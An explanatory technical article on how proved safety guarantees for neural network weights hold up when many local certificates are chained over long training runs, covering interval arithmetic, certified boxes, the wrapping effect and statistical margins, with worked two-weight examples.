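# How local safety certificates degrade when composed along long training trajectories

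## What is a local safety certificate, and what does it mean to chain certificates?

A local safety certificate is a proof, usually carried out by a computer, that a machine learning model keeps a stated property for every setting of its weights in some limited region, or after a single training update from some limited set of weights. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Each proof covers only a small region or one step, but a training run may take thousands of steps and end far from where it began. Chaining certificates means joining many local proofs end to end, so that the last one gives a guarantee about the finished model. Whether that guarantee is still useful after thousands of links depends largely on which of two kinds of chain is used.

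### Training as a repeated map

Collect all the weights of a model into one vector, θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the model does on its training data, and the gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − a∇L(θₜ)

The number a is the learning rate. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) treats the right-hand side as a map from one weight vector to the next, so training means applying the map repeatedly. Stochastic gradient descent, the variant generally used, computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, so the map differs from step to step. Fixing the order of the batches makes each step a definite map again.

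A model with two weights is enough to show most of what follows. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studies a tiny network that multiplies its input by x and then by y, and that should return 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is ½(xy − 1)². Writing r = xy − 1 for the error, one update takes the weights to

x′ = x − a·r·y and y′ = y − a·r·x.

With a = 0.1, starting at x = 1.5 and y = 0.5 gives r = −0.25, and the update moves the weights to 1.5125 and 0.5375. The product rises from 0.75 to about 0.81. Every point on the curve xy = 1 has zero loss, and the starting point determines which one the run approaches.

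### Specifications, certificates and intervals

A specification is the property that the model must satisfy. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) write it as a function φ that must not exceed a threshold δ. In their experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy on a given task, so a threshold of 0.1 requires at least 90% accuracy. For the two-weight model, let the specification be |xy − 1| ≤ 0.5, so the product xy must stay between 0.5 and 1.5.

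Testing can check this at one weight setting, or at a million. A certificate has to cover every member of a set, and the cheapest tool for that is interval arithmetic, which replaces each uncertain number by an interval that contains it. For a sum, the lower ends add and the upper ends add:

[0.8, 1.2] + [0.8, 1.2] = [1.6, 2.4]

For a product, one forms the four products of end points, here 0.64, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.44, and keeps the smallest and the largest:

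[0.8, 1.2] × [0.8, 1.2] = [0.64, 1.44]

This product lies inside [0.5, 1.5], so one interval multiplication proves that the specification holds for the infinitely many pairs of x and y between 0.8 and 1.2. The same rules apply to a real network because its output is computed from sums, products and simple activation functions. According to *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), each interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one.

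The square just described is a certified region, a set of weight settings all proved to satisfy the specification. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a connected region of this kind around the current weights a "locally invariant domain". The square is also a box, meaning that it gives each weight its own interval, independently of the others. A region needs some size to be useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that a region containing only the current weights is valid whenever those weights satisfy the specification, but it allows no updates.

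A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false, and complete if it confirms the property whenever it is true. Sosnin and colleagues use "certification" only for methods that are sound but incomplete, as nearly all methods in this field are. When an incomplete method fails to certify an agent, that failure is not evidence that the agent is unsafe. For example, *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) certifies agents that always take their most probable action. In a state with n safe actions, its test requires the probabilities of those actions to add up to more than n/(n + 1). The test is sound because, if the sum exceeds that threshold, at least one safe action has probability above 1/(n + 1) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. Suppose one action is safe, with probability 0.4, and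 two are unsafe, with probability 0.3 each. The agent takes the safe action, but the test is inconclusive because it requires a probability of more than 0.5.

A bound can also be true but vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, such as a guarantee of at least 0% accuracy. According to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026), worst-case analysis gives vacuous bounds on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, even for small networks, while numerical approximation gives tighter but unproven bounds. Length alone can also make a bound vacuous. Anisimov and colleagues cite a rival method, SPoRt, whose bound on the probability of a safety violation grows with the number of steps in an episode, so it rules nothing out once the episode is long enough.

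### Chains of certified regions

Suppose first that the trainer can read the exact weights after every update. Let R be a certified region, in which every weight vector satisfies the specification, and let it contain the starting weights θ₀. After each update the trainer projects the result onto R, replacing any weight vector outside R with the nearest one inside. If R is a box, this means clipping each weight to its interval. The weights θₜ therefore lie in R at every step t, so the model satisfies the specification throughout the run. Anisimov and colleagues prove their main theorem this way, for an agent that learns a new task while it must remain safe on an old one.

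Suppose the two-weight model is now trained on new data with a target output of 2, so that the loss becomes ½(xy − 2)², while the old specification still applies. Starting from x = y = 1 with a = 0.1, the first update takes both weights to 1.1 and the second takes them to about 1.187. The third would take them to 1.257, where the product is 1.58 and violates the specification. Clipping to the region found above returns both weights to 1.2 and the product to 1.44. Every later update moves the weights outside the region again, and clipping returns them to the same corner.

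The induction is trivial because projection puts θₜ₊₁ inside R whatever happened earlier. The safety guarantee is therefore as strong after ten thousand steps as after one, and it does not depend on the new data or the training algorithm. But projection limits learning. In the example, training pushed the parameter toward 2, and projection held it at 1.44. Anisimov and colleagues note that their theorem preserves safety on the old task but leaves open whether the region contains any policy that does well on the new one.

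A trainer can extend such a chain in two ways. The first is to certify a new region around the current weights, for the same specification, and continue training inside it. The trainer then accepts a new weight vector only if it lies in a region already proved safe. The second is used when tasks accumulate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute one region per task and project onto the intersection of these regions, since any point there satisfies every task's specification.

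### Chains of enclosures

Often the weights aren't known exactly because something in training is uncertain. Sosnin and colleagues consider three kinds of uncertainty, in which up to n training examples may be altered by an adversary within set limits, removed (as when users ask for deletion), or replaced with arbitrary others. Rounding has a similar but smaller effect. The reachable set is the set of all final weights that the possible versions of the data can produce. It is usually too complicated to write down, so one works with an enclosure, a simple shape proved to contain it.

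Let B₀ be an enclosure of all possible starting weights. For each update t, we compute an enclosure Bₜ that contains every result of applying that update to a point in Bₜ₋₁, under any allowed change to the data. By induction, the true weights after t updates lie in Bₜ. If every point in the last enclosure satisfies the specification, so does the finished model. The intermediate enclosures don't need to satisfy the specification unless someone uses the model before training ends.

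The argument depends entirely on the containment at each step, which must hold from every point of Bₜ₋₁, including points that no real run could reach, because the computation doesn't track which points those are. Each enclosure therefore inherits all the slack of the one before it, whereas each link in a chain of certified regions starts afresh from a known point.

The two-weight model shows this. The target is again 1, as it was originally, but an adversary can shift it to any value between 0.9 and 1.1 at each update. Both weights start at exactly 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. At the first update the error lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so each weight ends up in [0.99, 1.01]. For the second update, interval arithmetic gives a product in [0.9801, 1.0201]. Subtracting the target's upper end from the product's lower end, and its lower end from the product's upper end, gives an error in [−0.1199, 0.1201].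 Multiplying the error by the other weight and by 0.1, then subtracting the result from the old interval, gives about [0.978, 1.022] for each weight. Repeating this calculation gives the following figures, rounded to three places.

| Updates | Interval for each weight | Product, according to the box | Product actually reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.990, 1.010] | [0.980, 1.020] | [0.980, 1.020] |
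| 4 | [0.945, 1.055] | [0.893, 1.112] | [0.942, 1.060] |
| 8 | [0.815, 1.177] | [0.665, 1.386] | [0.919, 1.085] |
| 9 | [0.758, 1.229] | [0.574, 1.510] | [0.915, 1.088] |

The last column is easy to compute exactly because, as Hofmann observes, two weights that start equal remain equal, so the model reduces to a map in one variable. The adversary does the most damage by holding the target at 1.1 or at 0.9 throughout. The product then gradually approaches that value without passing it.

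Numerical analysts encountered this kind of chain first. A program that solves a differential equation starts from a measured value and computes each state from the one before, rounding as it goes, so it never has an exact state to test against a safe region. A guaranteed answer requires carrying a set of possible states through every step, which people have done since the 1960s.

### Looseness and falsehood

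At the ninth update in the table, the box allows a product of 1.51, just over the limit of 1.5, and the certificate lapses. The model's actual product still cannot exceed 1.1, however long the adversary continues. The bound is correct but too loose to prove that the product stays within the limit. Part of this looseness comes from what numerical analysts call the wrapping effect, the overestimation that results from enclosing each step's true set in a simple shape and starting the next step from that shape. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in neural networks that steer physical systems, where applying one-step bounds in sequence may give a coarse result. Its remedy is to bound two steps together as one problem.

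The other way a chain can fail is worse because the output shows no sign of it. Suppose a program rounds the ends of each box to the nearest tenth. After the first update, it rounds [0.99, 1.01] to [1.0, 1.0], so the second update starts from a single point again, and the program reports a product of exactly 1 from then on. Under a stricter specification, say a product of at most 1.05, it would certify a false claim from the fourth update on. Rounding lower ends down and upper ends up fixes this but makes the box slightly wider. Even one link without its containment invalidates the proof of every later link, however carefully the program computes the rest.

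A link in the chain can be false even when its arithmetic is correct. The certificates of Sosnin and colleagues assume that the starting weights, data order and training settings are the same in every run they cover, so they do not extend to a run that shuffles the data differently. Chains of certified regions can also fail if a region is computed from too little data. A specification about accuracy usually concerns all future inputs, but the region is computed from a finite sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues remark that a region computed from a single test example could be much larger than a valid one and would guarantee almost nothing. They therefore tighten the threshold by a margin that depends on the sample size. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 0.039 for a model fixed in advance, so a limit of 10% on the true error becomes a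 limit of about 6.1% on the measured error.

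## Can certified safe regions around known weights be chained without loss?

If a training run stays inside one certified region, a single certificate covers every update. Losses can occur only when the trainer needs another region, either because the current one has no room left or because a new task adds a specification. How soon that happens depends on how large a region the trainer can compute.

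### Computing a large region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start from a strong requirement on the training procedure. An update mechanism M takes the current weights θ and a dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. It is δ-safe if, for every possible D′,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where the expectation runs over inputs x and labels y from the old task. Since D′ may be anything, including data that an adversary chose, the definition cannot also demand good performance on the new task. Projecting updates onto a locally invariant domain, a connected certified region around θ, makes any mechanism δ-safe. If one such domain contains another, the best model in the larger one does at least as well on the new task, which is the reason for seeking the largest.

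Searching over all connected sets is intractable, so the method searches only boxes. For a candidate box and one labelled example, it passes intervals through the network layer by layer until every class has an interval for its score. The worst case combines the lowest score for the correct class with the highest score for every other class. If the correct class still has the highest score, every model in the box classifies the example correctly. Averaging the worst cases over all examples gives an upper bound on the measured error of every model in the box.

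This bound is pessimistic because interval arithmetic overestimates the range of the scores, and because the bound uses the worst weight vector for each example separately, although a real model uses the same one for all examples. Suppose a model has a single weight w between −1 and 1 and predicts "positive" when wz > 0. If there are two positive examples, at z = 1 and z = −1, every nonzero w gets exactly one of them right, so the error is 50%. The bound is 100% because each example has some w that gets it wrong.

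The size of the box and the bound both vary smoothly with the end points of the intervals, which allows a search by gradients. The search looks for a large value of

size of the box + λ × (δ − bound on φ over the box).

The search alternates between adjusting the end points to increase this quantity and updating the multiplier λ, which sets how heavily violations are penalised. It raises λ when the box violates the threshold and lowers it towards zero when the box meets the threshold with room to spare. Accuracy jumps when a prediction flips, so it has no useful gradient, and the search uses the probability assigned to the correct label instead.

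The search optimises a substitute for the real specification and may stop on the wrong side of the threshold, so the resulting box may not meet the real specification. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore finish by bounding the true accuracy over the box, and this bound is the certificate. Mistakes in the search can make the region small, but they cannot make the certificate false. The extra time is moderate. For two small image-classification tasks, a run took about 43 seconds, 13 of them for the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

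### Why the early layers end up nearly frozen

Interval bounds grow looser with every layer they pass through. Call half the width of an interval its radius. When both the weights and the inputs of a layer are intervals, each input adds

|W|·r_z + r_W·|z| + r_W·r_z

to the radius of the output, where W and z are the midpoints of the weight and the input, and r_W and r_z are their radii. The rule takes absolute values, so nothing cancels. Suppose each unit has 100 inputs, with exact weights of size 0.1 and mixed signs. If every input has radius 0.01, the output has radius 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is ten times as large. If the inputs varied independently and at random, most of the variation would cancel and the output would typically vary about as much as a single input.

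Each further layer of this kind multiplies the radius by ten. In a network of four such layers, a given radius on all the weights of the first layer adds about a thousand times as much to the output as the same radius on the last layer. This ignores the activation functions, which can narrow the intervals somewhat. Anisimov and colleagues search for the largest box, measuring size by the sum of the logarithms of the radii, which is equivalent to measuring volume. If the bound is roughly linear in the radii, the largest box has each radius inversely proportional to its effect on the output, so the first layer's intervals are about a thousand times narrower than the last layer's.

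Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect this pattern in their own regions and warn that the early layers of deep networks can effectively freeze. In their larger experiments, they froze those layers from the start. For Split-CIFAR, a benchmark of small photographs, they trained a ResNet18 image network on the first task and then updated only its final layer. For language models, they took fixed embeddings (vectors that represent a text) from five commercial and open models and trained one linear layer on top to detect hate speech. They certified a region for that layer on one dataset of toxic comments, then updated the layer on each of five other datasets. A similar experiment moved a sentiment classifier from English to other languages. In both language experiments, the certificates guaranteed a non-trivial accuracy on the original task, and accuracy on the new task sometimes matched an uncertified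 baseline.

A final linear layer is the most favourable case for interval bounds. Its inputs are exact numbers, each weight enters the calculation once, and each class score has its own weights, so interval arithmetic finds the exact worst case for each example. The only slack comes from letting different examples have different worst-case weights. Good certificates for a linear layer on embeddings are therefore weak evidence about regions in which all of a language model's weights can change.

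### Projections without a certificate

Work on fine-tuning whole language models mostly relies on projections that take less computation but have no proved safe region. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned the chat model Llama-2-7B on medicine, law and code in sequence. A combined score for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Their remedy uses 500 examples to estimate the weight directions on which safe behaviour depends, then removes most or all of the part of each task gradient that lies along those directions. Together with a penalty and occasional corrective retraining, this kept the score at 85.2. That is a large improvement, but it was measured after three tasks and does not bound the loss after thirty.

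Curvature is another reason to expect safety to degrade over longer distances. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes fine-tuning gradients that start with almost no component along the directions on which safety depends, and attributes the later damage to curvature. The two-weight model shows how a direction can be harmless at first and harmful later. If x rises by s and y falls by s from x = y = 1, the product becomes 1 − s², so its initial rate of change is zero. The product is 0.99 at s = 0.1 but 0.36 at s = 0.8, which is below the required 0.5. Clipping to the certified box [0.8, 1.2] stops the movement at s = 0.2, where the product is 0.96. A certificate over a region accounts for curvature because it covers every point in the region rather than extrapolating from the centre.

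Interval arithmetic can also constrain what a layer does without limiting each weight separately. *BARRIER* (2026), a method for erasing information from a model, bounds how much an update changes a layer's response over a chosen set of activations and adds that bound to the training loss as a penalty. Weights can then move far as long as the protected responses hardly change. The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so this method also doesn't provide a region onto which a trainer can project the weights.

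### The largest region need not be the most useful

The earlier specification requires xy to lie between 0.5 and 1.5. With the weights at x = y = 1, the largest box centred on them gives each weight a radius of about 0.22. A long, thin box with x between 0.55 and 1.45 and y between 0.97 and 1.03 also satisfies the specification. Its area is less than a third as large, but it is the better choice if the next task needs x = 1.4.

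Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. Their search was still enlarging the box after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that allowed the best learning on the second task had appeared early. They suspect that the later iterations mostly widened the intervals for weights that have little influence on the output. So they stop early, save several boxes during the search and certify each one. During later training, they project the weights onto the nearest saved box, or onto whichever gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

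They measured the effect on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In the hardest version, called class-incremental, the model must choose among all the digits seen so far without knowing which task an image comes from. With the plain region, accuracy on the second task was 0.20, below the 0.25 expected from guessing at random among the four digits seen so far. The certificate therefore protected the first task by almost entirely preventing the model from learning the second.

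Freezing some weights helped because it left the others more room to move under the same bound. Choosing which weights to freeze using only data from the first task gave a best accuracy of about 0.39, with 5% frozen. Using a small amount of data from the coming task raised the best accuracy to 0.73, with 82.5% frozen and the weights that mattered most for the new task left free. These are means over 15 runs, and single runs varied widely, with standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.25. Freezing 95% of the weights was worse than freezing none, with accuracy at 0.07 or less. A wrong guess about what the model must learn next would make the region less useful but would not invalidate its guarantee.

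Some tasks leave enough room without such a guess. Anisimov and colleagues trained agents to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then moved the holes. On a 4 × 4 grid, agents adapted by all three methods solved the new layout in all ten runs. On the old layout, 10% of runs were safe after ordinary retraining, 60% with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier, and 100% with projection onto a certified box, as the theorem requires. The agent's input includes a label for the current task, which makes the two layouts easier to reconcile. On an 8 × 8 grid, the projected agent did slightly worse on the new task. In a second game, collecting apples while avoiding poisoned ones, the projected agent remained perfectly safe on the old task, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The certificate did not protect reward because the specification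 covered only safety.

### Intersections when the old data are gone

A trainer who cannot keep the data of earlier tasks has to keep the weights inside the intersection of those tasks' certified regions. This is easy to compute for boxes. If one task allows a weight to lie in [0.8, 1.2] and the next allows [1.1, 1.5], both allow [1.1, 1.2]. The intersection contains the current weights as long as they satisfy the newest specification, because training never left the earlier regions. But the intersection can only shrink as tasks are added. If each task narrowed every interval by 10%, twenty tasks would leave about 12% of the original width.

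The certified accuracy on the first task therefore never falls, but chaining the regions restricts what the model can learn later. In the extreme case, the intersection of the regions contains no model that reaches the required accuracy on a new task, so no region exists for that task, although all the old guarantees still hold.

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, introduced chains of this kind with a method called InterContiNet. It trains on each task in two phases. The first adjusts the interval centres by ordinary training, within the box left by the previous task. The second fixes the centres, makes each interval as wide as the old box allows, and then shrinks them until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. If accuracy is 95.3% after the first task and the fraction is 95%,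 accuracy on that task's training examples can never fall below about 90.5%.

The table compares the average accuracy, in percent, of InterContiNet after five tasks with that of plain sequential training, learning without forgetting (which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, without any guarantee), and a model trained on all the tasks at once. In the "task known" version, the model is told which pair of classes to choose between. In the "same question" version, it always answers the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a digit is odd, about new kinds of images.

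| Benchmark and version | Plain training | Learning without forgetting | InterContiNet | All tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST, task known | 96.3 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Split-MNIST, same question | 64.6 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 99.0 |
| Split-MNIST, class-incremental | 19.0 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |
| Split-CIFAR, task known | 64.7 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
| Split-CIFAR, same question | 69.2 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 90.5 |
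| Split-CIFAR, class-incremental | 15.6 | 13.9 | 19.1 | 82.7 |

The gap to the last column is only partly due to the boxes, since learning without forgetting also falls short in most rows. On the photographs, however, the boxes lost much of the performance that method achieved when the task was known. In a longer test with 20 tasks drawn from 100 classes, InterContiNet could still learn at the end, so the region had not collapsed.

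Another of their experiments shows how loose the bounds are. They set the required fraction to 5%, so the guaranteed accuracy on the first task was below 5%, which is vacuous, yet the actual accuracy stayed above 90% through all five tasks. To get a useful guarantee, the trainer has to make the region much smaller than the size at which performance would actually suffer.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reuse the intersection but replace the shrinking phase with their search for a large box. They found that InterContiNet's intervals tend to collapse and that it needed learning rates ranging from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. On the pair of tasks they timed, InterContiNet took about 52 seconds to compute a region and their method took 13. Over five Split-MNIST tasks, their method matched uncertified methods in the class-incremental version and retained the first task better in the "same question" version.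 Average accuracy still declined with each added task in both versions. On the "same question" version of Split-CIFAR, their guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved.

### Moving the region when the old data remain

A trainer who keeps the old examples can move to a new box around the current weights instead of staying inside an intersection. In the two-weight model, the points (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give a product of 1. Four overlapping boxes connect them, but no single certified box contains both, because it would also contain (2, 1), where the product is 2.

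| Box | Interval for x | Interval for y | Range of the product | Weights on leaving the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.64, 1.44] | (1.2, 0.85) |
| 2 | [1.0, 1.4] | [0.7, 1.0] | [0.70, 1.40] | (1.4, 0.72) |
| 3 | [1.2, 1.7] | [0.55, 0.85] | [0.66, 1.45] | (1.7, 0.60) |
| 4 | [1.5, 2.1] | [0.45, 0.7] | [0.67, 1.47] | (2.0, 0.50) |

No slack carries over from the first box to the fourth, because the same absolute specification is certified again around each new weight vector. Certified regions chain without loss in the sense that the specification is as strong at the end as at the beginning.

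Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues implement such moves with a buffer of old data. If training inside the current region fails to reach a target accuracy on the new task, their algorithm draws 200 stored examples of each earlier task, computes a new region around the current weights and continues training. They allowed up to seven recomputations per task in the class-incremental version. On class-incremental Split-MNIST, the method with 15,000 stored examples outperformed A-GEM, an established technique that also uses stored data. Much of the lost freedom evidently came from discarding data rather than from certification itself.

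### Absolute and relative specifications

The argument for lossless chaining fails if the specification is defined relative to the previous version of the model. Suppose each update may make the model at most one percentage point less accurate than the last version. A model that starts at 95% accuracy can be at 45% after 50 updates, even though all 50 certificates were true. Better bounding methods cannot help, because a real sequence of updates can lose exactly one point each time.

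Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, prove a result of this form for fine-tuned language models. Before each update, the developer declares a set of inputs on which behaviour may change. The test measures drift, which is how often the new version decides differently from the old one on inputs outside that set. If the first and last versions disagree on an input outside all the declared sets, some pair of consecutive versions must also disagree on it. The total drift outside all the declared sets is therefore at most the sum of the drifts of the single updates. At 5% per update, this bound reaches 100% after 20 updates. The bound is exact when each update changes different inputs, all outside every declared set, and no later update reverses a change.

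Ordinary fine-tuning would use up this allowance even faster. Usama and Qadir trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, and 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects changed. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so a test of average accuracy would not have detected a problem. Training the model to reproduce its predecessor's decisions on ordinary prompts lowered the rate of changed decisions enough to certify it at 5%, but a 5% allowance per update still adds up over successive updates.

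The same problem occurs in drug trials, where a series of drugs that are each "not much worse" than the last can end with an ineffective one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this "bio-creep" for diagnostic software. An update could pass if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and was at most five points worse on the other. The simulated manufacturer proposed updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which one declined. Every two approvals therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the policy compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, both measures declined steadily. A policy that required each proposal to pass against every previously approved version limited the decline.

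Comparing each version directly with a fixed original keeps small permitted losses from adding up across updates. A limit such as "at most one point worse than the original version" is in effect an absolute specification, because the original does not change. However, software that has become much better can lose all its gains and still pass. In the simulations, when proposals first improved and then alternately declined and recovered, comparing them only with the original therefore worked about as badly as approving everything. A trainer can raise the threshold after each improvement, which strengthens the guarantee over time, but a stricter threshold makes the safe region smaller and so again leaves less room to learn.

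### The statistical cost of many certificates

The margin for a finite test sample comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For N examples and a failure probability β, the margin is √(ln(1/β) / (2N)), provided that the error on each example lies between 0 and 1. For 1,000 examples at 95% confidence, it is about 3.9 percentage points.

One such margin can cover a whole region. If a box of weights is chosen before the test examples are drawn, each example yields one number, its worst-case error over the box. The expected value of that number is at least the true error of every model in the box. Applying the inequality once to the average of these numbers therefore covers infinitely many models, including those reached by any update that stays in the box. The size of the statistical correction depends on the number of regions, and the number of updates matters only if each update needs its own region.

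With several regions, the probability that at least one certificate fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities (the union bound). To keep this sum at 5% over 1,000 certificates, each may fail with a probability of only 0.005%. The table assumes 1,000 test examples per certificate and a required accuracy of 90%.

| Certificates | Margin for each, in points | Accuracy the test must show |
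|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 93.9% |
| 10 | 5.1 | 95.1% |
| 100 | 6.2 | 96.2% |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 97.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.2 | 99.2% |

A thousandfold increase in certificates less than doubles the margin, whereas growth under a relative specification is linear. The accuracies in the last column are still hard to reach, because the worst case over the whole box has to meet them, and a box that meets 97% will be smaller than one that meets 94%. A trainer could instead restore the 3.9-point margin for 1,000 certificates by using about 3,300 examples for each. The calculation also requires that the test examples played no part in choosing the region, which in practice usually means fresh examples every time. With the 200 stored examples per task in the buffer experiments, even a single certificate would have a margin of 8.7 points. InterContiNet includes no margin, so its guarantees apply only to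 the examples used in training.

If the number of certificates a run will need isn't known in advance, the error budget has to last indefinitely. Usama and Qadir give the certificate for update t a failure probability of 6α/(π²t²), which adds up to α over an endless sequence. With α = 5% and 1,000 examples, the Hoeffding margin for the thousandth certificate would then be 9.3 points. Feng and colleagues discuss this problem as "alpha-death", in which tests sharing an error budget that is never refilled become so strict that good updates can no longer pass. They instead control errors only within a moving window, of 15 time steps in the simulations, which keeps the tests workable but gives up the guarantee over the model's whole lifetime.

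*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) controls the probability that any verdict is false across an entire sequence of model releases, and saves labels by checking only inputs on which the old and new versions disagree. In the cases that needed labels, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 for uniform labelling. But if each verdict tolerates a small loss relative to the previous version, those losses can add up to a large one even when every verdict is true.

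Part of the margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same margin whether errors are rare or common. A margin of two percentage points at 5% failure probability requires about 3,700 examples. Usama and Qadir's sequential test can certify a rate below 2% after 172 examples if none of them shows a change, and their formula gives at most 525 examples when the failure probability is a thousand times smaller. The same test works for any specification that counts rare failures. Anisimov and colleagues need no margin because they check every state in which an unsafe action exists, but this is possible only when the states are finite in number and can be listed.

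## Why do step-by-step bounds grow when the true set of outcomes does not?

Slack builds up from one update to the next in a chain of enclosures, as it did in the two-weight model until the certificate lapsed at the ninth update. Two mechanisms cause this growth. The dependency problem can occur with even a single weight, and rearranging a formula can remove it. The wrapping effect needs at least two weights and persists even when the program computes every interval exactly.

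### One weight: the dependency problem

Take a model with one weight θ and the loss ½cθ². The constant c is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, and the update is θ′ = θ − acθ. If ac = 0.1, the update is a contraction that brings any two starting points to 0.9 times their former distance. For a starting weight in [−1, 1], however, interval arithmetic gives

[−1, 1] − 0.1 × [−1, 1] = [−1.1, 1.1].

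Suppose a parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, and each update replaces it with θ − 0.1θ. After one update, the true range is −0.9 to 0.9. A bound that treats the two terms as independent gives −1.1 to 1.1, although θ would have to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second to reach the upper end. Each update therefore shrinks the true width by 10% but increases the computed width by 10%. After 100 updates, the true width is about 0.00003 times the original, and the computed width is about 13,800 times the original.

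Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, illustrate the problem with x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. Its values run from 1/2 to 2/3, but dividing [1, 2] by [2, 3] gives [1/3, 1]. The equivalent expression 1 − 1/(1 + x) contains x only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range. Similarly, writing the update as 0.9θ gives [−0.9, 0.9].

This problem arises at every step in programs that solve differential equations with guaranteed bounds. The obvious formula adds a computed change to the old box. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016) point out in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs* that the new width is then the old width plus the width of the change, so the box can never shrink, even if all the true solutions converge. A gradient step has the same form, since it subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the old weights.

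The standard remedy is a centred form, which Moore introduced in the 1960s. The program evaluates the step at one point of the box, usually the midpoint, and adds the distance from that point multiplied by the derivative of the whole step. For gradient descent this derivative is I − aH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With one weight it is 1 − ac, so the program does the subtraction before it uses any interval for θ. The method also works when the loss is not quadratic. If ac varies between 0.05 and 0.15 over the box, the width still shrinks by at least 5% per update.

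In the two-weight model, the original calculation multiplies each width by about 1.2 per update near x = y = 1, and the adversary's influence adds a little more. The centred form lowers the factor to about 1 and postpones the lapse from the ninth update to the fourteenth. But the deviations the adversary can cause, in which both weights move together, shrink by a fifth at each update. The box doesn't shrink with them because it also contains points where x is high and y is low. Some of those points lie on the curve xy = 1, where the gradient is zero when the target is 1, so the update doesn't move them. No run from x = y = 1 reaches these points, but the box includes them because a box can't encode the constraint x = y.

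### Two weights: the wrapping effect

Ramon Moore, who pioneered interval methods for differential equations, observed this second kind of overestimation in 1965. Lohner's *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect* (2001) explains it geometrically. When a set of solutions rotates, a box drawn around it includes points outside the set, and repeated boxing may make the enclosure grow exponentially. Zhang and Yap's *A Novel Approach to Initial Value Problems* (2025) reports that specialists have been trying to mitigate the effect since Moore pointed it out.

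Moore's classic example is the pair of equations u₁′ = u₂ and u₂′ = −u₁, whose solutions circle the origin at constant speed. Suppose the starting point lies anywhere in a square with sides of 0.1 parallel to the axes. The square rotates about the origin without changing size. After an eighth of a turn, its sides are at 45 degrees to the axes, and the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates that whole box, including the corners outside the true square, by another 45 degrees and encloses it in a new box that is wider by the same factor. After eight steps, the true square is back where it began, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide. Its sides measure 1.6, and after a second revolution they measure 25.6.

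A square of width w turned by an angle α, up to 90 degrees, spans w cos α + w sin α horizontally. Each step therefore multiplies the bound's width by cos α + sin α.

| Angle per step | Steps per revolution | Growth in width per revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 16 |
| 30° | 12 | 42 |
| 10° | 36 | 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 480 |
| approaching 0° | unlimited | 535 |

For a small rotation angle α in radians, each step enlarges the box by a factor of about 1 + α. A revolution takes 2π/α steps, so the total growth approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as α shrinks. Shorter steps therefore make the guaranteed bound worse, even though they normally make a numerical solution more accurate. Quarter turns cause no growth because the rotated square fits its box exactly.

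Neher and colleagues rotate the square [0, √2] × [0, √2] by 45 degrees, mapping each point (x, y) to ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2). Each variable appears only once in each formula, so the dependency problem does not arise, and interval arithmetic finds the exact range of both new coordinates, [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. The resulting box still contains points outside the rotated square. For example, no point in the original square maps to (2, 1), because the two coordinates require different values of x, √2 for the first and 0 for the second.

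### A converging iteration with diverging boxes

An example from signal processing shows how bad the result can be for a process that settles down. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studies a digital filter that computes each value from the two before it and an external input:

xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ + 0.047(uₙ₋₂ + uₙ₋₁ + uₙ)

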